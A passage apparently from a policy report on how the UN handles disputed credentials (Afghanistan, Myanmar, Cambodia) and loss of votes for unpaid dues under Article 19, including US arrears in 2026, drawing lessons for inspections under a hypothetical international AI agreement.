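| Accept one claimant | The chosen government's delegates | The other government | China in 1971, Haiti after its 1991 coup |
| Accept neither | Nobody | Both governments, and in practice the state | South Africa in 1974, though it had no rival |
| Defer | The delegates already there | The newcomer | Afghanistan and Myanmar |
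| Leave the seat empty | Nobody, for the time being | Both governments, and in practice the state | Cambodia in 1997 |

Accepting one claimant settles who holds the seat and lets every other UN body know whom to deal with. If the winner also controls the country, its delegate can make promises that the government at home can keep. But the Assembly then rewards whoever seized power. It can avoid that by accepting the ousted government, as it did after the coup in Haiti, when the Credentials Committee went on recognising President Jean-Bertrand Aristide's government. Aristide, however, had no power in Haiti until American troops brought him back in 1994.

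The Assembly could arguably accept neither claimant when one took power by force and the other has lost all control of the country. *The Legality of Denying a U.N. Member State's Delegation Credentials*, an article on the Taliban's claim, repeats Britain's 1974 objection that such a rejection amounts to a suspension. Accepting neither also deprives the population of its only voice in the Assembly over a dispute that most of them did not start.

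Deferral avoids both difficulties, since the Assembly endorses neither government and the state keeps its delegates. The practice predates the current disputes. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (1957) describes its use in the case of Hungary that February, three months after the uprising. The United States moved that the committee "take no decision" on the Hungarian credentials, because a foreign military intervention had installed the authorities that issued them. Spain did not recognise those authorities. The Netherlands supported the motion only because it was unclear whether the authorities represented Hungary. The motion passed by 8 votes to 1. The Soviet Union called it part of a campaign against socialist states.

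Eight governments could agree on "no decision" without agreeing on why. The United States made the same motion on Hungary again that December (UN General Assembly, 1957). By December 1962 it passed by only 5 votes to 4, according to a summary of the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (1962). Hungary had no rival delegation, so its delegates kept their places and lost only some prestige. When two delegations claim the same seat, declining to decide has a much larger effect, because one of them stays outside.

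Leaving the seat empty puts pressure on both sides. In July 1997 Hun Sen, one of Cambodia's two prime ministers, overthrew the other, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, who went into exile. Both men claimed Cambodia's UN seat. That September, Watkin and Barber (1997) reported in *Hun Sen left seatless at UN* that neither would get it. Diplomats called the decision the biggest blow so far to Hun Sen's bid for international legitimacy, and analysts expected it to push him towards a compromise and an election.

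Cambodia held an election in July 1998, the two parties formed a coalition under Hun Sen that November, and the coalition's delegates took the seat in December. This is the best evidence that a decision about a seat can help influence a government, but it is weak because donors had also suspended aid and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had postponed Cambodia's admission. Hun Sen also ended up in sole charge of the government, so he gave up little by compromising.

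### Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001

The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996 and drove out President Burhanuddin Rabbani. Both sides submitted credentials to the UN. The Credentials Committee deferred its decision four years in a row, according to Amirfar and colleagues. Rabbani's envoy kept the seat while the Taliban extended their control to most of the country. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised the Taliban government.

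The UN could not deal with Afghanistan through Rabbani's envoy alone. In October 1999 the Security Council wanted Osama bin Laden handed over for trial, and only the Taliban could do that. In Resolution 1267 the Council therefore addressed its demands to the Taliban, which it called an Afghan "faction", and it imposed sanctions when they did not comply. The Taliban still refused to hand him over. The Council could make demands of the Taliban without the UN giving them Afghanistan's seat, but it had little to offer in return for cooperation.

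Deferring a decision on credentials has an advantage where a new regime may not last. When the Taliban fell in late 2001, the Assembly had no earlier decision to reverse. If the Assembly had accepted the Taliban's delegates in 1997, their credentials would have expired with the session, but the acceptance would have strengthened the Taliban's claim to the seat in every later session.

### Afghanistan since 2021

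The Taliban returned to Kabul in August 2021 and nominated Suhail Shaheen as their ambassador to the UN. Myanmar's military was also claiming its country's seat, and The Diplomat (2021) reported that both regimes saw the seats as critical to winning recognition. On 6 December the Assembly adopted without a vote the Credentials Committee's deferral of a decision on both seats. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported that the current ambassadors would stay for the time being.

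Afghanistan's ambassador, Ghulam Isaczai, left his post later that month. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, another diplomat of the fallen republic, has since run the mission. He can attend meetings and speak, although Afghanistan has lost its vote over unpaid dues. The Taliban cannot send delegates to the Assembly or speak in its debates, and the mission does not take instructions from them.

Faiq holds Afghanistan's seat without a government behind him. Radio Azadi reported in Pashto, in *د افغانستان له استازي پرته د ملګرو ملتونو عمومي غونډه تر سره*, that the Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026 had ended without a senior Afghan representative for the fifth year running. Faiq said that he and his colleagues had tried to raise Afghanistan's problems at side events, but that the country needed someone in the main debates. Taliban officials, who agree with him on very little else, also complained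 about the absence, and both sides said that it isolated the country and hurt ordinary Afghans.

The Taliban do not represent Afghanistan at the UN in New York, but the UN has gone on working with them in Kabul. It kept its political mission there after the takeover. UN staff cannot do their jobs in Kabul without the Taliban's agreement, so the aid agencies have had to negotiate with Taliban officials over access, security and staffing. They had little choice, since some 23 million Afghans needed help by the end of 2021, according to UN News.

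### Myanmar from the coup to December 2026

Myanmar's military overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government on 1 February 2021. Later that month Myanmar's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the Assembly, and the military said it had dismissed him. Elected politicians and their allies formed a rival National Unity Government, and the ambassador declared his loyalty to it. The military proposed to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel.

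The committee deferred its decision in December 2021 and again a year later. The second time it also deferred a rival claim to Libya's seat, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, and said it could return to the three disputes at any time before the session ended. It has not accepted the military's delegates in any session since.

Kyaw Moe Tun has used the seat actively. In a statement published in Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar's UN representative* (2025), the National Unity Government counted 76 statements by him at UN meetings during the Assembly session that opened in 2024, and another 48 between September and mid-December 2025. So besides being denied the seat, the military faces a hostile diplomat who speaks at the UN in Myanmar's name.

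In 2026 it became harder to dismiss the military's claim as that of a temporary junta, because Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, became president after an election that critics called neither free nor fair. On 13 September his government announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status as ambassador and said he was occupying the office illegitimately, according to *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News. The announcement could not settle the dispute, because only Myanmar's government can recall its ambassador, and for five years the committee had declined to say which side was the government.

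The committee met on Wednesday 2 December and deferred its decision again, so Kyaw Moe Tun kept Myanmar's seat. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026) lists this year's nine members as China, Russia, the United States, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. The committee did not reject the military's credentials, and it could accept them next year without contradicting anything it has decided so far. A statement by 191 civil society groups on Burma Campaign UK's website therefore overstates the result in welcoming it as a "principled decision" and a public rejection of Min Aung Hlaing.

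The same statement, Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), concedes that the seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes. DVB, a Burmese news organisation, counted 63 military airstrikes and at least 100 deaths in the two weeks before the committee's decision became public. The military evidently wants the seat, since it keeps asking for it, but after almost six years without it, the military shows no sign of fighting the war differently to get it.

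### Why China, Russia and the United States accept deferral

China, Russia and the United States sit on the Credentials Committee every year by established practice, according to a briefing by SAC-M (2021), a group of independent experts on Myanmar. The three disagree about Myanmar, since China and Russia support the military-appointed government (Radio Free Asia, 2026). Yet all three have let the committee defer its decision without a vote. They have not publicly explained why, but their interests suggest a reason.

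None of the three has a veto in the committee or the Assembly. If China and Russia forced a vote on Myanmar, they could lose it. In June 2021 the Assembly condemned the coup by 119 votes to 1, with both abstaining. A similar majority might accept Kyaw Moe Tun's credentials outright. Deferral keeps him in the seat but leaves the military's claim open, so its supporters can try again every autumn.

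Deferral lets the United States keep both Myanmar's military and the Taliban out without having to persuade a majority to endorse exiled governments that control little or no territory. China, Russia and the United States also have reason to avoid a precedent for judging governments by how they came to power or how they treat their people. China and Russia could be judged that way themselves, and the United States has spent decades protecting Israel from credentials challenges.

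Reuters reported in September 2021, citing diplomats, that China and Russia would not object to Kyaw Moe Tun keeping Myanmar's seat for the moment as long as he did not speak during that month's gathering of world leaders. He withdrew from the list of speakers and told Reuters that he knew of the understanding. An article in Just Security later condemned governments that claimed to defend human rights for making a "corrupt bargain" over Myanmar's representation. In an extract published by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, the article called it puzzling that democracies such as the United States had gone along.

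Deferral is easier to understand if each country is comparing it with a vote it might lose, rather than with its preferred result. Deferral has also continued despite changes in policy. Russia formally recognised the Taliban government in July 2025, but more than a year later Faiq was still running the Afghan mission.

### Different answers in other UN bodies

Resolution 396 (V) was meant to prevent UN bodies from reaching conflicting decisions. It recommends that they take account of the Assembly's attitude, but when the Assembly has deferred its decision for years, they have to guess what that attitude is.

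The UN's trade and development conference, UNCTAD, met in Geneva in October 2025 and received documents from two delegations, each claiming to represent Myanmar's government. UNCTAD's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2025) says that its committee took no action on either set, pending guidance from the Assembly's Credentials Committee, and therefore accredited no delegation from Myanmar. In New York, by contrast, the Assembly's deferrals had kept Kyaw Moe Tun in his seat. China and Russia sat on both committees. The guidance did not come, because the Assembly approved another deferral two months later.

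The International Court of Justice, by contrast, dealt with the military. The Gambia had sued Myanmar there in 2019, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. After the coup, the Court accepted a new agent (the person who formally represents a state in a case) from the military's side. In February 2022 the National Unity Government tried to appoint its own agent and withdraw Myanmar's objections to the case. According to Amirfar and colleagues, the Court kept corresponding with Myanmar's embassy in Belgium, whose ambassador had sided with the military. At the hearing that month, the Court's president said only that the parties to a case are states, "not particular governments".

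Claus Kress, a judge whom Myanmar had appointed to the case before the coup, objected that the change of agent needed a legal explanation. The Court's judgment recorded the date of the letter that replaced the agent but gave no legal explanation.

The military's representatives appeared again when the Court heard the main case in January 2026. *Myanmar begins defence in landmark genocide case at UN World Court* (Mishra, 2026) names Ko Ko Hlaing as Myanmar's agent. CNI Myanmar (2026) reported that he was a minister, that the attorney general, Thida Oo, went with him, and that he had also led the delegation in February 2022. Kyaw Moe Tun therefore spoke for Myanmar in New York while a minister of the government that had dismissed him spoke for it in The Hague.

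On 19 November the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, to prosecute those responsible and to pay compensation, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Myanmar dismisses the UN court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing's spokeswoman called the judgment unfair.

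Whatever its legal reasons, the Court had practical reasons to deal with the military, which held the files and commanded the soldiers whose conduct was at issue. The Court had also ordered Myanmar in 2020 to report regularly on what it was doing to protect the Rohingya, and Ko Ko Hlaing told the judges that Myanmar had done so. The National Unity Government was more cooperative, since it wanted to drop Myanmar's objections, but it could not have written those reports or carried out most of the judgment.

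### Inspectors and the authority in control

A government that breaks an AI agreement will rarely have a rival government with a delegation at the UN, so the parties could not rely on this kind of demotion to punish violations. They could still face a dispute over which government represents a country if a coup or civil war broke out where data centres were under inspection.

Suppose Karsia, the invented country whose president lost power to a group of generals, has joined such an agreement. The inspectors suspect that a data centre outside the capital is carrying out a forbidden training run. Their request for access goes to the president's ambassador, who holds Karsia's seat. He agrees immediately, because a finding against the generals would help his cause. His consent may make the inspection lawful, but the generals issue the visas and their soldiers guard the site, so the inspectors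 cannot get in unless the generals also agree.

Declarations would go wrong even earlier, because the ambassador cannot list the chips in the data centre or say how much electricity it uses. The records are in Karsia, and the officials who keep them no longer answer his calls. Inspectors would have little to check his declaration against, and if he files none, Karsia is in breach for reasons he cannot control. The other parties may then penalise the wrong government.

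The National Unity Government has already tried to give consent of this kind by declaring that Myanmar accepted the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. This would let the Court's prosecutor investigate crimes committed there. When Amirfar and colleagues wrote in August 2022, the prosecutor had not taken a position on the declaration and appeared to be waiting for the Assembly. In 2014 the prosecutor's office had said that it defers to the Assembly on who may accept the Court's jurisdiction for a state. If the Assembly postpones a decision on who represents a state, it can therefore delay an investigation by another body, even when the authority with the seat has invited the investigators.

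Seating the authority in control would remove much of this difficulty. The lawyers' memorandum of 1950 offers a good argument for doing so, because its test is who can actually carry out a member's obligations. But control can be divided. The genocide judgment requires safe conditions for the Rohingya in Rakhine State, where the military is fighting the Arakan Army, an armed group that wants autonomy for the state. Neither the ambassador in New York nor the government in the capital could promise inspectors safe passage across that front line.

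### Working contacts without recognition

Supporters of deferral can reply that leaving the ousted government's ambassador in place does not stop the UN from working with whoever holds power in the country. Members also insist that seating a delegation is not the same as recognising a government. When the Assembly approved the 2025 credentials report, Ecuador, Argentina, Peru and Paraguay said this did not mean they recognised Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Welcoming International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*.

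An episode from the 1950s gives this reply some support. In late 1954 the Assembly asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to obtain the release of American airmen imprisoned in China. China's Communist government had no UN seat, and the Assembly had just condemned it. Hammarskjöld flew to Beijing in January 1955 and presented himself as acting under his own authority as Secretary-General, not on the Assembly's behalf. China released the airmen that summer. Hammarskjöld still saw a drawback in the government's lack of a seat, and joked that it helps a negotiator to have the other side in the room.

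Afghanistan is a harder test, because the UN has needed the Taliban's cooperation continuously rather than once. The Taliban have let in a great deal of aid but have also set terms, and in April 2023 they banned Afghan women from working for the UN. When the UN invited them to a meeting of envoys in Doha in February 2024, they refused to come unless they were the only Afghans there. Secretary-General António Guterres said they were demanding treatment that would to a large extent be similar to recognition. The Taliban attended the next meeting, that June, after the UN left Afghan women's representatives and civil society groups out of the main sessions.

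In August 2024 the Taliban barred Richard Bennett, the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on Afghanistan, from entering the country. His work was much more like an inspector's than aid work is, because he gathered evidence of what the authorities were doing and published it. The Taliban still admitted aid workers, who brought food and money, whereas Bennett's work could only bring them bad publicity.

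Working contacts without recognition are therefore possible, but an authority without a seat will allow them mainly when it gains something from them. Myanmar's military went to The Hague to defend itself, and the Taliban work with the UN in Kabul because Afghans need aid. The generals in Karsia would gain nothing similar from admitting inspectors looking for a forbidden training run, so somebody would have to offer them a benefit in return, and the seat is the obvious thing for them to ask for.

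## Taking away the vote for unpaid dues under Article 19

Credentials disputes are about who governs a country or how they govern it. Article 19 of the Charter instead takes away a state's Assembly vote for unpaid dues, regardless of who governs it, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto this.

### How a state loses its vote and gets it back

The UN bills its members for the regular budget (which pays for staff, conferences and political missions), for peacekeeping and for international criminal tribunals. Unpaid bills of all three kinds count towards a state's arrears. Voluntary donations do not count, nor do dues to separate agencies such as the World Health Organization, which have their own rules.

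On 1 January the UN Secretariat compares what each state still owes from earlier years with what it billed that state for the preceding two full years. If the debt is equal or larger, the state has no vote. The Secretary-General sends the Assembly's President a list of the states affected, with the minimum each must pay to fall below the threshold. A state can pay at any time and vote again once the UN receives the money. The new year's bills do not become arrears until the following January.

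Suppose the UN bills Karsia, the invented country, $1 million a year, and Karsia pays nothing for two years. On 1 January of the third year it owes $2 million, and it cannot vote because its debt equals its dues for the preceding two years. Paying one dollar would restore its vote. But if Karsia pays nothing more that year, it will owe almost $3 million the next January and will have to pay about $1 million to vote again. A state near the threshold therefore has to pay roughly a full year's dues every year to keep its vote, but it never has to reduce the old debt.

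The minimum payment can be tiny. In 2021 Niger needed to pay $6,733, while Iran needed more than $16 million.

A state on the list cannot vote in the Assembly's plenary meetings or main committees, or in the elections the Assembly holds for other UN bodies. It keeps its seat and can still speak and propose resolutions. Article 19 does not apply to the Security Council, where a permanent member in arrears would keep its vote and veto.

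A state that cannot pay can ask for an exemption by writing to the Assembly's President at least two weeks before the Committee on Contributions, a group of eighteen experts, meets in June. The Assembly expects evidence of hardship, such as figures for government revenue, foreign reserves and debt. The Committee gives its advice, the Assembly's budget committee (the Fifth Committee) drafts a resolution, and the Assembly usually decides in October. An exemption lasts only until the session ends the following September, so a state that needs another may have no vote for the first weeks of each new session.

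### How close the United States came

The UN charges the United States 22% of its regular budget and 26.15% of its peacekeeping costs. In 1994 Congress capped the peacekeeping share it would pay at 25%. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), a summary of research for Congress, attributes the build-up of peacekeeping debt to this gap. But on a peacekeeping bill of $5.3 billion, the gap comes to only about $60 million a year, which is too little to explain the recent jump.

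Most of the recent growth came from bills the Trump administration did not pay. In the year to 30 September 2025, the American peacekeeping debt rose from $883 million to $2,356 million, and the regular-budget debt from $995 million to $1,495 million, as the UN's management chief, Pollard (2025), reported in *The United Nations Financial Situation*. Including $32 million for the tribunals, the United States owed $3,883 million.

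That was not quite enough for the United States to lose its vote in 2026, according to Eugene Chen, a former UN official. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, Chen (2025) expected the debt to pass $5.3 billion during 2026 unless the United States paid. He wrote that it might have to pay around $1 billion to vote in 2027. He thought a payment of that size highly unlikely and predicted that the United States would lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

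The US debt to the UN had reached about $5 billion by August 2026, according to *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026). The UN then received $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September.

The threshold for January 2027 is the sum of the American bills for 2025 and 2026, which we can estimate from published totals. The UN billed its members about $3.5 billion for the regular budget in 2025 and $3.3 billion in 2026, and the American share, 22%, is about $1.5 billion. Peacekeeping bills are harder to estimate because the UN bills for each mission separately and its peacekeeping year starts in July. It issued $5.3 billion in peacekeeping bills between July 2025 and April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The Assembly then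 approved a budget of $5.1 billion for the following year, as Navarro (2026) noted in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*. The estimate below assumes $5.3 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Tribunals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated threshold: US bills for 2025 and 2026 | 1.50 | 2.77 | 0.02 | 4.29 |
| US debt before the September payments | 2.04 | 3.01 | 0.04 | 5.09 |
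| US debt after the September payments | 1.31 | 2.91 | 0.04 | 4.26 |

The UN Secretary-General's spokesman gave Russian media the figures for the debts after payment, as Vesti reported, except for the tribunal debt, which is carried over from April. The United States was about $800 million over the estimated threshold before the payments and almost exactly at it afterwards. The estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars, mostly because of peacekeeping, so it cannot show whether the United States was still over the threshold after paying.

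The UN has the actual bills, and its spokesman Farhan Haq said the payment had removed the risk of Article 19 applying to the United States in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026). In August, Chen had told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January unless it made further payments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* (2026).

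The relief is temporary because the United States, like Karsia, is so close to the threshold that it will have to pay about a full year's bills, roughly $2 billion, every year it wants to keep its vote.

China also owes a great deal but is far from losing its vote. At the end of April 2026, its unpaid bills came to about $1.3 billion. That is less than two years of its regular-budget dues, even before adding its peacekeeping dues to the two-year total.

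### How much of the payment the threat explains

The United States paid at least $987 million in 2026, including $160 million in February. This was very close to the $1 billion that Chen had estimated it would need, and it left more than $4 billion unpaid. The amount suggests that the United States paid to keep its vote, since it would have paid more if it simply wanted to settle its debts and could have paid less if it did not care about the vote.

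But the $725 million may have been one year's regular dues, since it is almost exactly 22% of $3.3 billion. The timing also does not fit the threat particularly well. The United States could have paid more than three months later, at the end of December, and still kept its vote in 2027. It paid a week before President Trump was due to speak to the Assembly, when the UN was warning that it might run out of cash to pay its staff.

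The United States had other reasons to pay. The President's 2026 budget request would have ended American funding for the UN's regular budget and peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). But both houses of Congress voted to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* (2026). The administration had also demanded UN reforms in return for its money, and by September the UN had cut its regular budget by about 7% and abolished some 2,900 posts. The UN's spokesman had insisted in April that dues are a treaty obligation and not open to negotiation, according to China Daily's *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026). Even so, the administration could present the cuts at home as something it had won.

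Reuters asked the administration in August why it was paying and got no immediate answer. Without one, it is reasonable to think that Article 19 gave Washington a deadline and a minimum for a payment that other pressures also favoured, though it probably does not account for the whole sum. One earlier case supports giving the threat some weight. In 1999 the United States was also close to the threshold, and after years of argument over UN reform, Congress released enough money late in the year to keep the vote. Then too, Congress attached demands for reform to the money, so its wish to keep the vote is hard to separate from its wish for reform.

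### The crisis of 1964 and 1965

The Assembly has faced a permanent member that crossed the threshold and refused to pay. That time, the Assembly gave way.

The dispute was about paying for two peacekeeping forces. The Assembly created the first in 1956 to separate Egyptian forces from those of Israel, Britain and France after the Suez invasion. The Security Council authorised the second in 1960, in the newly independent Congo. The Assembly billed all members for both. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay for either, arguing that only the Security Council could raise a force and decide how to finance it. France paid for the Suez force but not the Congo force, arguing that the Assembly could not oblige a state to pay for an operation of this kind that the state had not agreed to support.

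In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter requires members to share as the Assembly decides. The Court answered yes in July 1962, by nine votes to five, in an advisory opinion known as *Certain Expenses*. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. Article 17 speaks of expenses in general and does not limit them to administrative costs, so it covers what the UN spends on carrying out its purposes.
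2. Keeping the peace is one of those purposes. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for it, which leaves some responsibility to the Assembly.
3. Only the Council can order enforcement action against a state. But neither force was an enforcement action. Egypt had consented to the Suez force, and the Congo's government had asked for the other.
4. The costs were therefore expenses of the UN, and the Assembly could bill members for them.

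The Assembly accepted the opinion that December, but advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than $50 million and had crossed the threshold, and France was due to cross it on 1 January 1965. The United States insisted that the Assembly apply Article 19. The Soviet Union warned that it might reconsider its membership if it lost its vote.

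Members put off the opening of the session from September to 1 December 1964 while they looked for a compromise. They did not find one, so they agreed to do only business that nobody would insist on putting to a vote, which meant they did not have to decide whether the Soviet Union could vote. The Assembly elected its President, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, by acclamation. It admitted new members and kept the UN's finances going, also without a vote. It also had to choose new members of the Security Council, which normally takes a secret ballot, so delegations told the President their preferences privately and the Assembly approved the outcome without a formal vote.

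Albania, which had fallen out with Moscow, tried to end the arrangement in February 1965 by demanding a return to normal voting. Quaison-Sackey ruled against it, and Albania appealed. In the session's only recorded vote, the Assembly upheld his ruling by 97 to 2, with 13 abstentions. The United States let the vote go ahead, saying it was purely procedural and had no bearing on Article 19.

The United States gave up that August. Its new ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that the Assembly was plainly unwilling to apply the article and that his government would not block normal business. But if other members could choose which UN activities to pay for, he said, the United States reserved the right to do the same when it had strong reasons. On 1 September the Assembly agreed that nobody would raise Article 19 over the two forces, and voting resumed. American governments have withheld parts of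 their dues since the 1980s. In 2026 these "policy-based withholdings" came to about $153 million, including money for the UN Human Rights Council and for the agency that helps Palestinian refugees.

### Why the United States paid and the Soviet Union did not

Money was a small part of the 1964 dispute. The Soviet Union denied that it owed anything, and paying would have meant accepting that the Assembly could bill it for military operations it opposed. In 2026 the United States disputed the size of its debt and withheld some money on principle, but it did not deny that it owed regular dues, so it could pay $725 million without conceding anything about the UN's powers.

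The other members also had more to fear in 1964. The Soviet Union had threatened to leave if it lost its vote, and many newly independent states did not want to lose one of the two superpowers over a rule that the UN had barely used. The United States could not get the support it needed from them. By 2026 the UN had been applying Article 19 to smaller states for decades, and the Secretariat would have routinely added the United States to the list in January without any government having to campaign for it.

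The United States paid before the deadline, so the Assembly did not have to decide whether to enforce Article 19 against the country that hosts the UN and pays more of its costs than any other. Its payment therefore does not show that the rule now binds great powers. If the United States had refused to pay, some members would probably have looked for a way around the rule, as they did in 1964.

### Whether the loss is automatic

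In 1964 the two sides also disagreed about how the penalty takes effect. The United States argued that a state loses its vote automatically when its arrears reach the threshold. Article 19 provides that such a state "shall have no vote", and gives the Assembly only the power to make an exception. The Soviet Union replied that losing the vote suspends a right of membership. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for such a suspension, so in the Soviet view the Assembly had to approve the penalty before it took effect.

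The American reading fits the text better. Under Article 5, the Assembly "may" suspend a member, while Article 19 leaves no such choice. If the Assembly had to vote to impose the penalty, it could spare a state that cannot pay by not imposing it, so the exception for such states would be largely unnecessary. Later practice also supports the American reading. Each January the Secretary-General reports which states have reached the threshold, and those states lose their votes without any decision by the Assembly.

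Even an automatic rule needs people to carry it out. Somebody has to calculate the debt, the Secretary-General has to send the letter, and the President has to refuse to count the state's vote if it casts one anyway. Small states do not usually resist. In 1964 the members all foresaw the penalty and avoided it by arranging their work so that they did not have to vote. A body that makes most of its decisions by consensus could do this more easily, and losing the vote there would matter little to a member.

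### Iran, Venezuela and Afghanistan

Iran lost its vote in January 2021. Its foreign minister called the decision unfair and blamed American sanctions, which stopped banks from handling Iranian money. That June, with permission from the US Treasury, Iran paid the UN with some of the billions of dollars that the sanctions had frozen in South Korean banks. It recovered its vote, then lost it again the following January. Within weeks, South Korea paid about $18 million from the same frozen funds, again with American approval, restoring Iran's vote.

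Iran clearly valued its vote, since it twice made the effort to recover it. But for a while the United States had practical control over whether Iran, one of its main adversaries, could vote in the Assembly. Article 19 allows an exemption for this sort of difficulty, when the cause is beyond a state's control, but Iran recovered its vote both times by paying.

The penalty depends on a state wanting its vote back, so it can achieve little against a state that has got used to living without one. Venezuela, for example, has gone without its vote for years, including in March 2022, when the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In January 2022 it needed to pay about $40 million to vote again. In September 2025 it owed $38 million for the regular budget and $94 million for peacekeeping, according to Pollard's figures, and the peacekeeping debt was still $94 million the following April.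 American sanctions and an economic collapse made payment difficult. Venezuela's governments also had many more urgent uses for $40 million, and the amount needed to regain the vote rises as the debt grows.

In October 2025 the Assembly agreed that Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe had failed to pay for reasons beyond their control and let them vote until the session ended, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries* (2025). Afghanistan asked for an exemption but did not get one. Its delegate complained that this was the second year in a row without one. He blamed Afghanistan's crisis largely on the Taliban, whose conduct he said was beyond his country's control.

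Afghanistan owed $905,450 for the regular budget at the end of September 2025, Bolivia $1.2 million and Sao Tome and Principe $451,812. Sao Tome and Principe, a small island state, pays the minimum rate of about $34,000 a year, so it owed some thirteen years of regular dues. The Assembly did not publicly explain why it treated Afghanistan differently. The disputed seat may have made the request for an exemption harder. The delegate who made the request belongs to a mission with no access to the Afghan treasury, so he could not easily document the country's revenue and reserves. The Taliban could document them but have no standing to apply.

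The exemptions for Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe ended with the session in September 2026. To vote in the 2026–27 session, each needed to pay its minimum or obtain a new exemption. The Secretariat will recalculate the list during that session, on 1 January 2027, and the UN expects the United States to stay off it.

### A penalty that depends on arithmetic

The main advantage of Article 19 is that a state can lose its vote without any other state accusing it. In 1974 the Assembly spent weeks arguing about whether South Africa's government represented its people. Unpaid dues don't require such a debate, because the UN and the debtor can check the same bills. When Niger lost its vote in 2021, no other state had to denounce it, and Niger could pay without admitting to anything worse than missing a payment.

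The rule also gives the state a clear way to regain its vote. Governments may bargain over the terms on which a suspended state returns, but Article 19 leaves them little to bargain over. The Secretary-General's letter states the amount the state must pay, and once it has paid, its opponents cannot raise the amount or delay the return of its vote. South Africa, by contrast, had to wait for the Assembly to invite it back, and Yugoslavia had to apply for membership again.

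But the threshold is far too high to protect the UN's finances from nonpayment by its biggest contributor. The United States can owe around $4.3 billion, more than the UN's whole regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, and still keep its vote. The UN warned in May that it had enough cash to meet its obligations only until the middle of August. By the time a large debtor loses its vote, the organisation may already have cut the work that the dues were meant to fund. An AI inspectorate that relied on a few large contributors could also run out of money for inspections while all its members could still vote.

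Another financial rule, still in force that May, made the problem worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members, even if it underspent because some of them had not paid. Pollard warned that the UN might have to return about $1.3 billion in 2027 that it had never collected. This would reduce members' next bills, and the UN would start the year with even less cash.

The rule is also harder on poor states than it looks, even though it measures each state's debt against its own dues. In September 2025 the United States owed about 1,650 times as much for the regular budget as Afghanistan did, but only Afghanistan had lost its vote. The United States can make the minimum payment when it wants to, while a government with no foreign currency may not be able to. According to a United Nations summary, Uruguay's delegate, speaking in 2026 for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing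 countries, complained that one member owed a disproportionate share "despite having the capacity to pay". The exemption is supposed to correct this imbalance but, as in Afghanistan's case, it brings back the political judgment that the arithmetic avoids.

Finally, Article 19 applies only to unpaid dues. Russia kept its vote in the Assembly throughout its war in Ukraine because it had paid enough of its dues. North Korea could also vote, despite its nuclear tests, because it was not far enough behind. In September 2025 it owed only $170,162 for the regular budget.

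## Keeping inspectors in a country that has been demoted

The General Assembly has no inspectors, so its cases cannot show whether a demoted state would keep letting inspectors in. Better evidence comes from the IAEA, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which does similar work for chemical arms. Between them, they have taken rights or services away from South Africa, Israel, North Korea and Syria. Taiwan lost its place at the IAEA completely, but inspectors kept going there.

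Five cases are too few for statistics, and each government was already in a much larger dispute when it lost its rights. Comparing what inspectors could reach before and after the penalty helps, as does checking what else changed in the meantime.

### Where the duty to accept inspectors comes from

The IAEA can take away a member's vote without ending inspections in that country because, as its lawyers pointed out in 1988, safeguards agreements do not depend on membership. Some of these agreements cover only particular reactors or materials, often because a foreign supplier insisted on inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country and lasts as long as the state stays in the NPT, even if it leaves the IAEA.

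The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, allows the General Conference of all members to suspend a state by a two-thirds majority if the smaller Board of Governors recommends it. The Conference cannot expel a state, as American diplomats in Vienna pointed out in a 1979 message quoted in the notes to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Austria*.

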